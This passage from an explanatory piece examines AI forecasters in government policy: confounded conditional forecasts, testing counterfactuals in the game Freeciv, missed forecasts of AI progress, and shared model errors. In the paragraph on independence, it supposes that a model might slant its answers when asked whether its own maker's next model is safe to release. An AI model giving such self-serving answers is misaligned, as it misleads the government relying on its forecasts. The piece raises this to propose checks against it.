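A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a government about the effect of a policy. Suppose countries inspect AI companies mainly when they are worried about an accident. Accidents might then be more common in countries with inspections, even if every inspection reduced the danger. The government needs to know what would happen if it added inspections and nothing else changed.

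An AI forecaster could try to separate these effects by estimating many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. To test whether the estimates are right, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success in the game would be encouraging but limited evidence, because Freeciv follows rules its designers wrote, and nobody knows how a world with superintelligent machines would work.

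AI systems have also done badly at forecasting AI progress, the subject on which governments most need help. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. One missed forecast at 5 percent proves little, but it fits the long series of underestimates that Todd found.

Using AI forecasters would also bring back the problem of independence. In a survey of the makers of the spring contest's leading AI systems, the ten best-placed respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Ten such systems might agree because they share a model's mistakes. If a government asked them whether OpenAI's next model was safe to release, it would also be relying on a product of the company that wanted to release it. The government could reduce this risk by using models from competing companies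 and checking whether each model's answers differed when the question involved the company that made it.

AI forecasters can already help with the jobs in the first table that take a lot of work but no special authority. They can update thousands of short-range forecasts every day, look for errors in a published model, and estimate how a forecast would change under different assumptions. De Neufville describes a system that read Amharic election results from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question. But they cannot read evidence that Anthropic has redacted or require a minister to reply.
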